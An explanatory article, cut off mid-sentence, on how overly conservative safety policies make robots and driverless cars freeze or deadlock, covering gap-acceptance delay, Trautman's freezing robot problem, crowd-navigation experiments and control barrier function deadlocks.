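# How overly conservative safety policies fail among other agents

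## What makes a safety policy too conservative

Driverless cars and other robots share roads, pavements and warehouse floors with people and with one another. Engineers protect people by limiting what these machines may do, for example by requiring them to keep a minimum distance or to stop when their sensors lose track of a pedestrian. These limits prevent collisions, but a machine that makes only the movements it can show to be safe may stand still indefinitely, hold up everyone behind it, or stop where others run into it. Engineers call such behaviour overly conservative.

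Here, an agent is anything that chooses its own movements, such as a robot, a car or a pedestrian. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A car's policy covers decisions such as changing lanes or overtaking, which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) separates from sensing the road and operating the steering and brakes. A safety constraint is a condition that the agent must never break. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) expresses it as a set of failure states that the system must stay outside, such as all those in which two vehicles touch. The paper enforces the constraint with a safety filter, a layer that replaces the planned action only when necessary.

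Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot may still be some way from an obstacle but already moving too fast to avoid it. Designers therefore add a margin of extra distance, time or probability between the agent and a collision. For example, in the US National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022), the gap in traffic that a pedestrian needs is the length of the crosswalk divided by walking speed, plus an allowance, three seconds by default, for setting off and getting clear at the far side. The size of the allowance is partly a judgement, unlike the walking time, which depends on the road.

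In game theory, a best response is the action that serves an agent best given what the others do, and an equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. Suppose two cars meet at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each car's best response is to go if the other waits and to wait if the other goes. One car going while the other waits is therefore an equilibrium, and there are two, one for each car that could go first. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, since either driver would do better by going, but it can still happen if both policies forbid entering the bridge while another car is waiting at the far end.

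### Worst-case and probabilistic rules

A worst-case rule permits an action only if it cannot lead to a collision, whatever the other agents do within some assumed range of behaviour. A probabilistic rule permits an action if the probability of a collision is no higher than a stated limit.

How conservative a worst-case rule is depends almost entirely on the range of behaviour it assumes from others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, and they show that no car in traffic can meet that standard. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway is surrounded by other cars and cannot ensure that none of them will hit it. Forbidding it from being there, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Human drivers cope by making reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave.

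Narrower worst-case rules can work. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) describes a filter for groups of agents that do not know one another's next moves. Each agent tests its own action against the worst that the others could do. According to the paper, this may look overly conservative, but it should restrict agents only close to unsafe states. Any action that passes one agent's test is guaranteed to keep the whole group within the shared constraint. However, an agent may find no action that passes, even where a central planner controlling all the agents would find one.

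*Human-AI Safety* (2024) is more critical of pessimistic assumptions where people are involved. It argues that designers who lack good models of human behaviour have fallen back on rigidly pessimistic assumptions, which often make automation overly conservative even in ordinary encounters. The two views can be reconciled by considering where the agents operate. A filter that intervenes only near unsafe states will seldom do so in an open yard, but it will intervene constantly in a corridor or a merging lane, where agents are close to such states most of the time.

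Probabilistic rules avoid the parking-lot problem because they tolerate remote possibilities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents in human driving at about one per million hours, and suppose that society would want machines to achieve one per billion. Such a target needs a unit (per hour, per trip, per manoeuvre) and evidence, which is hard to gather when accidents are so rare. To support the figure by driving alone, a company would have to log on the order of a billion hours, or some thirty billion miles, and start again after each change to the planning software.

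A probabilistic rule depends on a forecast, so it can forbid as much as a worst-case rule when the forecast is vague and the permitted probability of collision is small. Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, a survey of 138 works, that weighing collision risk during the search for a path makes planners safer but can make them overly conservative under uncertainty. One planner in the survey allows for this by permitting more risk at the later steps of a plan, where forecasts are vague in any case.

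### Safety and liveness

People want a machine to do its job as well as avoid harm. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For a program, a safety property might be that it never gives a wrong answer, and a liveness property that it eventually finishes. For a delivery robot, the safety property is that it never hits anyone and the liveness property is that it eventually delivers the parcel, and proving either one does not prove the other.

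Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), an essay from a software newsletter, points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. This is almost exactly true of software. It is also true of many constraints on a parked robot, which obeys every speed limit, never runs a red light and never drives into anybody. Park and colleagues base their safety guarantee on the same fact. In their single-robot experiment, the filter always keeps in reserve a plan that ends in a complete stop, after which the robot stays stopped and so remains safe at every later step. This assumes that nothing will hit the stationary robot, which is reasonable among fixed obstacles but not on a motorway.

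Liveness is also harder to check. A safety failure happens at a moment that an investigator can point to. A liveness failure never does, because an agent that has stood still for an hour might yet move in the next minute. Engineers therefore settle for practical tests. *The Irrational Machine*, for example, a 2025 paper on faulty robot behaviour, flags "paralysis" when a robot's planner has run more than a set number of cycles within a time window while the robot has not taken a step. Among the causes it lists are collision margins so conservative that they rule out every candidate first step. (Where a usable way forward did exist, roboticists speak of freezing.)

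Adding a deadline to a liveness requirement makes it checkable, but the resulting rule, such as "cross within two minutes", is strictly a safety property, because it has been broken once two minutes pass without a crossing. If the deadline conflicts with the rule against collisions, the designer has to decide which takes priority. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) treats safety and liveness as separate requirements, with a filter for each.

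### When caution becomes excessive

Some refusals are correct, so the machine that refuses most often isn't necessarily the most conservative. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports on a safety gate that approved motion in 56.4% of its decision cycles on a clear path and in none at the top of a stairwell. The gate was right to refuse every time at the stairwell. A staircase going down contains no object to bump into, so a check for obstacles alone would have approved forward motion in all 361 cycles there.

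Park and colleagues offer a better measure. Ideally, a filter overrides the planned action only when that action would leave no safe continuation. Their filter cannot check every continuation, so it draws a sample and overrides the action when none of the sample is safe. They call the filter ε-restrictive if, whenever it overrides, the probability of drawing a safe continuation is at most ε. At ε = 0, it overrides only when no safe continuation is left. This measures needless interference with the robot's own plan, but not how that interference affects anyone else.

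Some safety margin is worth having, even if only for smoothness. The least restrictive filter in the Hamilton-Jacobi paper leaves the controller alone until the system reaches the edge of the unsafe region, then pushes the controls to their limits, which produces jittery, overly aggressive motion near obstacles.

A policy is overly conservative if its safety margin is so large that enlarging it further no longer lowers the total risk to everyone, including passengers, pedestrians and the drivers behind, or if it blocks progress without improving safety. Slowness alone does not make a policy overly conservative. If giving up some speed actually reduces risk, whether the trade is a good one depends on how much risk people will accept.

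A car that waits for a child to finish crossing is not too cautious, even if the driver behind is impatient. Setting off earlier would endanger the child, and the wait lasts only seconds, so the car still reaches its destination.

A car's safety policy is too conservative if the car waits forever at a busy junction, rejecting gaps in which it could cross with time to spare because the policy requires longer ones. The extra seconds protect nobody and keep the car from ever leaving. If no usable gap ever appeared, the safety margin would not be at fault, and the car should have taken another route.

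The last case is a car that stops in a live lane because it cannot classify an object at the roadside. It satisfies its own safety constraint, since its speed is zero and it has plenty of room ahead. But traffic is approaching from behind, and each second the car stays still exposes its passengers and the approaching drivers to a risk of collision they would not otherwise face. This is induced risk, the danger an agent creates by stopping, braking or waiting. The policy is too conservative if the stop induces more risk than it removes. The same stop would clearly be right if a person were lying on the road ahead. Whether a policy is too conservative therefore depends on the alternatives available at the time, and cannot be judged from the manoeuvre alone.

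### The price of a longer gap

The junction case has a tidy mathematical form, provided that nobody reacts to the waiting car. The car will enter only when it sees a gap of at least T seconds. Traffic engineers call such a threshold the critical gap. Vehicles pass at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of q per second (a Poisson process). The mean wait W is then

W = (e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q

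W. F. Adams derived this in 1936 for pedestrians, assuming that gaps in traffic are random and that a person waits for one longer than a fixed safe interval. Weiss sets out these assumptions in *An Analysis of Pedestrian Queueing* (1963). Troutbeck and Brilon, in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, also use "Adams' delay" for cars, to mean the average wait of a vehicle on a side road that has hardly any other traffic.

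In random traffic, the chance that a gap lasts at least T seconds is e^(−qT), so the car rejects e^(qT) − 1 gaps on average before a long enough one arrives. The rejected gaps are all shorter than T, with a mean length of 1/q − T/(e^(qT) − 1). W is the mean number of rejected gaps times their mean length. The results below are for one vehicle every two seconds (q = 0.5).

| Gap required, T | Share of gaps long enough | Mean number turned down | Mean wait |
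|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 22% | 3.5 | 4 s |
| 5 s | 8% | 11 | 17 s |
| 8 s | 2% | 54 | 99 s |

The mean wait grows exponentially as the safety margin increases. Suppose that the car normally clears the junction in three seconds and, on a sluggish start, in five. Going from T = 3 to T = 5 then adds about 13 seconds of waiting and covers the sluggish start, which many people would think worthwhile. Going on to T = 8 adds another 82 seconds and protects only against something rarer still. At T = 20 the mean wait is about twelve hours. A car with no faults can therefore wait "forever" because one number was set too cautiously.

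These waiting times may not be accurate. In *Adams' formula revised*, Cowan (1984) objects that drivers keep a headway of around two seconds and travel in bunches, so Adams's formula should do badly in heavy traffic. The example's flow of half a vehicle a second is heavy, because at a two-second headway it would fill a single lane completely, and in Cowan's own model the wait then grows without limit. The example makes more sense for traffic added up over several lanes. But Cowan's revised formula still contains an exponential in the required gap, so the steep rise does not depend on Adams's simplification. Troutbeck and Brilon also acknowledge that real drivers are inconsistent and may take a gap shorter than one they have already refused. A machine with a hard threshold never does this, so it fits the theory better than the people for whom Adams devised it.

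All of this changes when other agents respond to the car. They may make room. The National Academies' manual notes that where drivers yield, pedestrians wait considerably less than Adams's formula predicts. Other agents may also wait, which leads to deadlock if each is waiting for the other. Drivers who learn that the car always gives way may take advantage of it, since going first has become their best response. The car may also endanger others, such as a driver behind who does not expect it to stop. A policy can try to prevent all these effects by changing lanes only into gaps so large that nobody else has to adjust, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that interpretation of carefulness as over-cautious because a car that followed it would block traffic.

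## The freezing robot problem

A robot crossing a busy room has to plan around people whose next movements it can only estimate. If its planner rates every path as unsafe, the robot stops or makes a long detour, even where a person would have walked through. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. They attributed it to planners ignoring the robot's own effect on the people around it, whereas roboticists had usually blamed poor prediction of where people would go. In a Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) worked out the argument in full and tested it in a lunchtime crowd.

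### How uncertainty closes every path

The planners under criticism work in two stages. They predict where each person will go from that person's own position and speed, ignoring everyone else. Then they look for a robot path that avoids all the predictions, by minimising an expected cost J:

J(path) = average, over all the ways the crowd might move, of (path length + collision penalties)

The robot takes the first step of the cheapest path, observes the crowd again and repeats the search.

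A simple predictor assumes that people keep their present velocity, apart from small random accelerations. Each new observation corrects the estimate of where a person is now, but not of where that person will be in three seconds, so the uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. A few seconds ahead, the areas that people might occupy overlap and cover the floor, and every path has a high probability of collision.

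Take a corridor with 4 m of usable width, so that the robot's centre can be anywhere from 0 to 4 m across. Each person blocks a strip to either side of their predicted position. Its half-width r is 0.6 m at the present moment, to allow for both bodies and a small margin, and it grows by 0.4 m for each second t of look-ahead, because the person may drift sideways:

r = 0.6 + 0.4t

Two people walk towards the robot, one 1 m across the corridor and the other 3 m across. At t = 0 they block the strips from 0.4 to 1.6 m and from 2.4 to 3.6 m, which leaves 0.8 m clear between them. At t = 1 the half-width of each strip is 1 m, so the strips run from 0 to 2 m and from 2 to 4 m and close the corridor. A robot that will meet these people in two seconds finds no safe path, although it could pass between them with its full margin if they kept walking straight.

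Replanning helps a little. When the two people are only half a second away, r has fallen to 0.8 m and a gap of 0.4 m reopens. According to Trautman, the roboticists Du Toit and Burdick built on this with a planner that holds the uncertainty at a constant low value instead of letting it grow, since the robot will keep replanning anyway. In the corridor, r would stay near 0.6 m and the middle would stay open. Trautman accepts that this works, but only if the crowd is sparse enough.

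### Why perfect prediction can still freeze the robot

Trautman shows that the robot can freeze even if the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk. In that case there is nothing to average over, and J is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for hitting people whose paths are already fixed. Each additional person takes up some of the limited floor area, so the lowest achievable J rises with the size of the crowd. Uncertainty can only raise it further, because it spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor.

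The 2010 paper expresses this as a lower bound on the cost of any planner. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, reprint the passage. In words, the bound is

average, over all the ways the crowd might move, of (cost of the best path for that movement)

The lower bound on a planner's average cost assumes full knowledge of how the crowd will move. It is the cost of the lowest-cost path through each possible crowd movement, averaged over all such movements. A real planner must choose a path without that information, so its average cost cannot be lower.

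For example, suppose the crowd is equally likely to leave the left or the right side of a room open, and the planner receives a penalty of 10 for an open path and 100 for an obstructed one. A planner with perfect foresight always receives 10. A planner that must choose a side in advance receives 55 on average, so foresight reduces the average penalty by 45. If people always obstruct both sides, both planners receive 100 and foresight makes no difference.

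The corridor shows the same thing with four people in it, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 m across, and no uncertainty, so that r stays at 0.6 m. Their strips run from the wall to 1.1 m, from 0.9 to 2.1 m, from 1.9 to 3.1 m, and from 2.9 m to the other wall. Each overlaps the next by 0.2 m, so there is no gap, and a better sensor or predictor can't open one. But if the middle two people each move slightly more than 0.1 m aside, a gap opens at the 2 m line. Pedestrians make adjustments of this size all the time. Trautman's overhead recordings include a group walking shoulder to shoulder that spreads apart as someone approaches from the other direction.

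The proof is idealised in places. Trautman's minimum cost rises without limit as people are added, but a real floor holds only so many. In practice, the robot freezes when even the lowest-cost way forward has a higher cost than waiting, which depends on how heavily the designer penalises collisions. Four people in a row will pass in a few seconds, so the robot stays frozen only if others follow them. The bound also assumes that the crowd moves in the same way whatever the robot does, which is the assumption Trautman and Krause wanted to overturn.

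*MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) reports a simulation that comes close to the case of perfect prediction. The planner received the exact positions of simulated pedestrians and the correct rule of motion for each, a straight line or a circle. The robot had 20 seconds to travel 14 m at up to 2 m/s. It hit nobody in 300 runs, but it ran out of time in 7% of runs with one pedestrian, 22% with four and 59% with seven. Lack of room was probably only part of the cause, because the planner weighted closeness to people a thousand times more heavily than closeness to the goal. Mundane attributes the waiting to this kind of over-weighting and suggests lowering the weight when every path has a high penalty.

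### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

An obvious fix is to predict people's movements given the robot's path, assuming that everyone gives way to it. Trautman and Krause reject this because it amounts to assuming that the robot controls the crowd. With four people in the corridor, the planner could send the robot straight at the person at 1.5 m because the model predicts that this person will step aside. They write that such a robot would be "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. Their objection is to the assumption that everyone yields, but a model could also predict that people yield sometimes or partly, as game-theoretic planners do.

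Their own solution treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and assigns a probability to each combination of paths, the robot's included:

p(all paths | observations) = (1/Z) × ψ × (product of the individual predictions)

Each individual prediction is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole smooth curves rather than over positions at single moments. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new part is ψ, which links the individual predictions. It is a product of factors, one for each pair of agents at each time step:

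1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model enforces it. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the agents are in the same place, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. Combinations in which two agents nearly collide therefore become very improbable, while those in which all the agents keep clear of each other are hardly affected. Trautman and Krause call the model interacting Gaussian processes.

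In the corridor, the model gives a low probability to the combination in which all four people walk straight ahead and the robot drives through the middle. It gives a much higher probability to the combination in which the middle two people drift outwards by a little over 0.1 m. A drift that small is only slightly less likely than walking straight, and the extra room raises ψ. If this combination is the most probable, the robot heads for the middle.

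The robot takes one step, observes the people again and recomputes. If the person at 1.5 m keeps walking straight, each observation makes it less probable that they will sidestep late, until in the most probable combination of paths the robot goes around them. Trautman stresses that the data override the initial expectation of cooperation. In the model where everyone gives way, no observation can override that expectation.

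The method still assumes that its model predicts people's behaviour correctly. Trautman, Ma and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* and write that "presumably, this is untrue". People may also treat a robot differently from another pedestrian, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

### The dining-hall experiment

Trautman and colleagues tested the idea in Caltech's Chandler dining hall at lunchtime, with five to thirty people present. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.3 m/s had to travel 6 m through a 20 m² area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Over three months, the team attempted about 800 runs and collected data on 488.

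The robot's appearance mattered because people can only make room for a robot they have seen. The first version was a low platform carrying a laptop and a camera, and diners barely noticed it once the crowd was denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The team built it up to roughly the bulk of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

The team could not let the robot hit anyone, so they used emergency stops to score safety. Trautman walked within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within 1 m of a person or a wall and neither the robot nor the person was making progress towards avoiding a collision. A run that ended this way counted as unsafe, so "unsafe" means that Trautman judged a collision to be imminent. He had designed the cooperative planners, so his judgement could have been biased, and the team acknowledge that his presence probably influenced the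 crowd.

The experiment compared three planners that could steer freely. The non-cooperative planner predicted each person's movement separately, using a detailed model of the food stations that diners walk between. The basic cooperative planner used interacting Gaussian processes and assumed a single destination for each person. The multi-goal cooperative planner used interacting Gaussian processes with the detailed destination model.

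| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe | Share at equal crowd densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 80 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Basic cooperative | 89 | 25 | 28.1% | about 42% |
| Multi-goal cooperative | 108 | 21 | 19.4% | about 32% |

The basic cooperative planner did better than the non-cooperative one, even though its model of where individuals were going was cruder. This is the study's most direct evidence for Trautman and Krause's diagnosis, since better individual prediction did not make up for ignoring cooperation.

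The headline percentages exaggerate the difference because the non-cooperative planner faced dense crowds more often. About 46% of its runs were at densities of roughly 0.55 people per square metre or more, compared with 27% for the basic cooperative planner and 19% for the multi-goal one. The last column of the table corrects for this by reweighting each cooperative planner's results in each density band to match the non-cooperative planner's mix of crowds. This reduces the multi-goal planner's advantage from a factor of three to a factor of two. The correction is rough because some bands contain fewer than ten runs.

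Cooperative planning let the robot operate in denser crowds, but all three planners failed above 0.8 people per square metre. On the team's scale, one person per square metre is a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. Above 0.8, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 15 of 16 runs, the basic cooperative planner in 11 of 14, and the multi-goal planner in all five.

When the non-cooperative planner found no way through the crowd, the robot usually crept along the walls instead of stopping. Its steering was too imprecise to avoid contact there, and in one run it hit a wall while trying to make way for people. This is why Trautman counts needless evasive manoeuvres as part of the freezing robot problem and warns that they can be dangerous as well as slow.

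A fourth planner, a reactive one that could only drive straight ahead and choose its speed, literally froze. Every tenth of a second it predicted people's positions half a second ahead, discarded any speed with a collision probability above 0.3, and took the fastest that remained. If none remained, the robot stood still. It had no unsafe runs in 80, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it made almost no progress until the crowd thinned. Trautman called it "just too cautious". The planner looked only half a second ahead, so uncertainty about the distant future cannot be the reason. Its inability to steer surely contributed, so the 0.55 figure does not establish a limit for reactive planners in general.

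Six people also drove the robot by remote control for a total of 85 runs. They found crowd densities above 0.4 people per square metre challenging and densities above 0.8 extremely difficult, but they outperformed the planners at every density. When the multi-goal planner completed a run, it was nearly as fast as the human drivers in most crowds.

### ORCA and learned navigation

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) is a standard method for steering robots among other moving agents. For each neighbour, it rules out the velocities that would soon lead to a collision, assuming the neighbour will do part of the avoiding. The robot then takes the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule as each agent taking "half of the responsibility" for avoiding a collision.

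ORCA assumes that each neighbour will do a fixed share of the work of avoiding a collision. Each neighbour still rules out some of the robot's possible velocities, and in a dense crowd there may be none left. The dining-hall team tried an earlier method from the same family but abandoned it. Their tracking data were noisy, and the robot sometimes failed to respond to a person walking directly at it.

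The alternative is to let a robot learn by trial and error in simulation. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a policy this way in a 3 m by 3 m arena with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians and tested it with up to 21, for densities of 1.22 to 2.33 people per square metre. They ran 500 episodes at each density, and their main measure is the share in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

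| Pedestrians in the arena | People per m² | Learned policy | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.22 | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| 21 | 2.33 | 86.4% | 74.8% |

With 11 pedestrians, the learned policy and ORCA hardly differ. With 21, more than the learned policy had met in training, it leads ORCA by almost twelve percentage points, even though ORCA received the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues also measured freezing as the share of time steps in which the robot was almost stationary. The learned policy's share stayed below 1% at every density, while ORCA's was much higher and rose with crowd density.

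Part of the improvement comes from how the training penalises closeness to people. Adding a penalty for each nearby pedestrian makes moving look worse as the crowd grows, the same effect that raises J in Trautman's argument. Zhang and colleagues scale the penalty down when many people are near. Without this scaling, the policy's success rate with 21 pedestrians falls from 86.4% to 80.4%.

The learned policy avoided freezing, but this led to some collisions. It reached its goal in more than 98% of episodes at every density, but in the densest crowd, about one episode in eight ended with the robot at its goal after at least one collision. That collision rate may be acceptable in a simulator but would not be in a hospital corridor.

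The other limitation is that the simulated pedestrians follow a programmed rule, so none of them stops to talk, looks at a phone or walks up to inspect the robot. The simulated densities are also hard to compare with real ones. Diners at Caltech were shoulder to shoulder at one person per square metre, and the simulated crowd is more than twice as dense.

Other planners try to keep the robot away from places where it might get stuck. Frozone (2020) predicts where pedestrians are heading, marks a "potential freezing zone" where the robot would probably freeze or get in people's way, and steers around it. According to Zhang and colleagues, its published tests went no higher than 0.10 people per square metre, far sparser than a busy dining hall.

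Probst and colleagues argue that planners are prone to freezing when they reject every path with a predicted conflict. Their planner gives such paths a lower score instead. It also discounts conflicts that are still uncertain, because people who have time and room to move will usually avoid a collision. If the uncertainty about both the robot's and the pedestrian's position has doubled by the time they would meet, the planner cuts the estimated collision risk to a quarter. Most planners do the opposite and score a path lower when it is more uncertain. The discount is reasonable only because a separate short-range planner handles imminent collisions.

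### A test among museum visitors

In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a learned planner outside simulation, in a science museum on a busy holiday. Their robot looks for a group moving in a useful direction and follows the path it has already opened, instead of looking for gaps between people. A learned policy picks a point to follow, and a conventional short-range planner steers towards it while keeping clear of pedestrians.

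Simulations run before the museum trials show how much depends on whether people react to the robot. The simulated pedestrians responded to it in one version and followed recorded paths, ignoring the robot, in the other.

| Method | Reached goal, people react | Reached goal, people do not react | Collided, people do not react |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| ORCA | 77% | 61% | 26% |
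| SARL, an earlier learned policy | 78% | 24% | 71% |

None of the three planners collided with anyone when the pedestrians reacted. ORCA's failures in that setting were all timeouts, even though the pedestrians were also running ORCA and so did their share of the avoiding. ORCA assumes the robot can move sideways, which this one could not, and that may explain some of the delay. A planner can therefore look good or bad depending on how the experimenter has programmed the crowd. Real people usually react, but not always, and not always in time.

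In the museum, the robot crossed a wide area 20 times, often past around ten people. It moved with, against and across the flow of visitors, and Zhu and colleagues observed no collisions or freezing. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because 20 crossings are few and no other planner made the same crossings for comparison. The experiment was also permitted only on the condition that a supervisor held a handle on the robot at all times, so visitors who made way may have done so for the supervisor.

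### When stopping is the right choice

A robot in a dense crowd should sometimes stop. Trautman claims only that a usable way forward "typically exists". The dining-hall results support this for moderately dense crowds, where human drivers made progress and the reactive planner did not. Above 0.8 people per square metre they do not support it, because the drivers struggled and every planner that kept moving was usually unsafe. At that density, it is sensible for a robot to wait for the crowd to thin out.

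Whether a stop is needless also depends on what the people nearby would have done. The pedestrians in Mundane's simulation followed fixed tracks, and a simpler planner that ignored their future movement collided in 82% of the densest runs. Waiting, which Mundane calls "safe but suboptimal", was clearly better. With pedestrians who would have stepped aside, many of the same stops would have counted as freezing.

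A robot cannot always tell in advance whether people will make way for it, but it can often find out at little risk. In the corridor with four people, it could steer towards the 2 m line while they are still several metres away, slowly enough to stop in time. If the middle two drift apart, it continues. If they are deep in conversation, or one of them is a child who has not noticed the robot, it is right to stop. The dining-hall robot could do this safely because at 0.3 m/s it halted almost at once. A heavier or faster machine needs more room to stop, so it must give up the attempt earlier.

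The way a robot stops also affects whether people can tell what it is doing. Trautman and colleagues found that a completely motionless robot is hard for people to interpret, since it might be switched off or waiting for them to pass. When a collision was imminent, their cooperative planner stopped the robot's forward motion but kept turning it on the spot in search of a way through. One diner noticed and kept stepping round to stay in front of it, which the team named the "robot dance". The turning showed that the robot was still trying to get past, which people need to know before they can decide to let it through.

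## Deadlock among agents that all yield

A frozen robot stands still because its planner rejects every way forward. In a deadlock, two or more agents each wait for another to move, so they all keep waiting. The two cars at the one-lane bridge deadlock if both give way. Both planners have judged the road correctly, and the cars lack only an agreement about which goes first.

In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) distinguish this mutual yielding from freezing and from livelock, in which agents keep adjusting their movements but make no progress, as when two people in a corridor repeatedly step to the same side.

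Better prediction does not necessarily end a deadlock. Each car's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on a decision the first car has not yet made. If each planner predicts that the other car will go, both cars wait, and if each predicts that the other will wait, both enter the bridge. Even a perfect copy of the other car's software may not help, because two identical programs given mirror images of the same scene compute the same answer. Planners based on game theory still need a way to agree on one of the bridge's two equilibria. A remedy for deadlock has to make the two cars behave differently, and remedies vary mainly in how they do this.

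### Control barrier functions

Much of the mathematical work on deadlock concerns safety filters built on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For two round robots, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, use

h = D² − D_s²

where D is the distance between the robots and D_s is the smallest distance allowed.

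Because robots that are still far enough apart may be closing too fast to stop, the filter also limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the positive constant γ. With γ = 1 per second, h can fall by up to 8 per second when h = 8, but by only 0.5 per second when h = 0.5. At h = 0 it cannot fall at all, so robots that start in a safe state stay in one. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) explain that a larger γ restricts the robot less but makes the filter more short-sighted, while a smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier.

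The filter sits between the planner and the motors. It receives the planned velocity û and passes on the nearest velocity u that satisfies the condition for every neighbour:

minimise ‖u − û‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh for each neighbour

If the planned velocity already satisfies every condition, the safety filter leaves it unchanged. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers have used such filters for adaptive cruise control, two-legged walking and quadrotor flight.

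The filter guarantees safety but not liveness, because only the planned velocity directs the agent towards its goal, and the filter follows that velocity only as closely as safety allows.

### Two robots head-on

Suppose two robots face each other on a line, and each has its goal somewhere behind the other. They can move in any direction. The smallest distance allowed is 1 m, γ is 1 per second, and each planner asks for 0.5 m/s straight ahead. If the robots share the safety condition equally, each may approach the other at no more than

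γ(D² − D_s²) / 4D

| Distance between robots | Highest approach speed allowed | Actual speed of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.20 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.67 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.38 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.21 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

The filters start to slow the robots at 2.4 m. Five seconds later the robots are 1.02 m apart and moving forward at 8 mm/s. Both planners still output 0.5 m/s, and both filters cancel almost all of it. Grover and colleagues define deadlock as a state in which the filter's output is zero while the planned velocity is nonzero because the robot has not reached its goal. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) gives the equivalent definition for robots that control their acceleration.

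The filter does not make the robot step aside as a person would. The safety condition limits only the part of the velocity that points at the other robot. Adding a sideways part would not loosen that limit, and it would take the robot further from the planned velocity, which the filter is designed to match.

Grover and colleagues prove that the robots halt in this way no matter how strongly each controller drives its robot towards its goal. If one controller is more aggressive, the two filters intervene at different times and the robots meet at a different place, but they still stop there.

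The result depends on exact alignment. If the two robots meet one degree out of line, a small sideways part of each planned velocity passes the filter, and the robots slide around each other. At 0.5 m/s and 1 m apart, they are side by side in about five seconds and can then drive on. Grover and colleagues show that the two-robot deadlock states have measure zero, so a randomly chosen state has zero probability of being one. Sensor noise made the alignment so hard to achieve on real robots that the researchers had to start the experiment with the robots already in the deadlocked position.

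Robots that all yield can still get past each other on an open floor, but in a narrow corridor they have no room to do so and can deadlock. Driverless taxis that meet on a street with one free lane have the same problem.

### Undesired equilibria

Control engineers call such a standstill an undesired equilibrium. Here an equilibrium is any state that a system does not leave by itself, whether or not the agents are making their best responses. Grover and colleagues describe deadlock as a balance of forces in which the pull towards a robot's goal exactly cancels the push from the neighbours at the minimum distance. Deadlock therefore always occurs at the edge of the safe region, with the robots as close together as the filter allows.

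The head-on standstill is unstable, so a small disturbance ends it. Other standstills are stable, and the system returns to them after a small disturbance. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, prove that a filter can create stable standstills even for a simple linear system with a single convex obstacle. Nearby starting points all lead to the same stable standstill, so the system can get stuck without exact alignment.

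Reis and colleagues propose a modified controller that avoids undesired equilibria at the edge of the safe region. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria for a broad class of systems and offers another modification. This modification removes every undesired equilibrium inside the safe region, but at the edge it removes only those where the controls have no immediate effect on h. It therefore doesn't remove the head-on standstill, where either robot could immediately increase the distance by backing away.

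With three robots, deadlock is a practical problem. Grover and colleagues place them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with its goal on the far side of the centre. They prove that if the controllers are identical, the triangle shrinks until every pair is at the minimum distance, and then all three robots stop. Three Khepera robots did the same in the laboratory and stayed stuck until someone intervened.

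For larger groups, Grover and colleagues count the possible deadlock patterns, where a pattern specifies which pairs of robots are at the minimum distance. With N robots (N ≥ 3) there are at least

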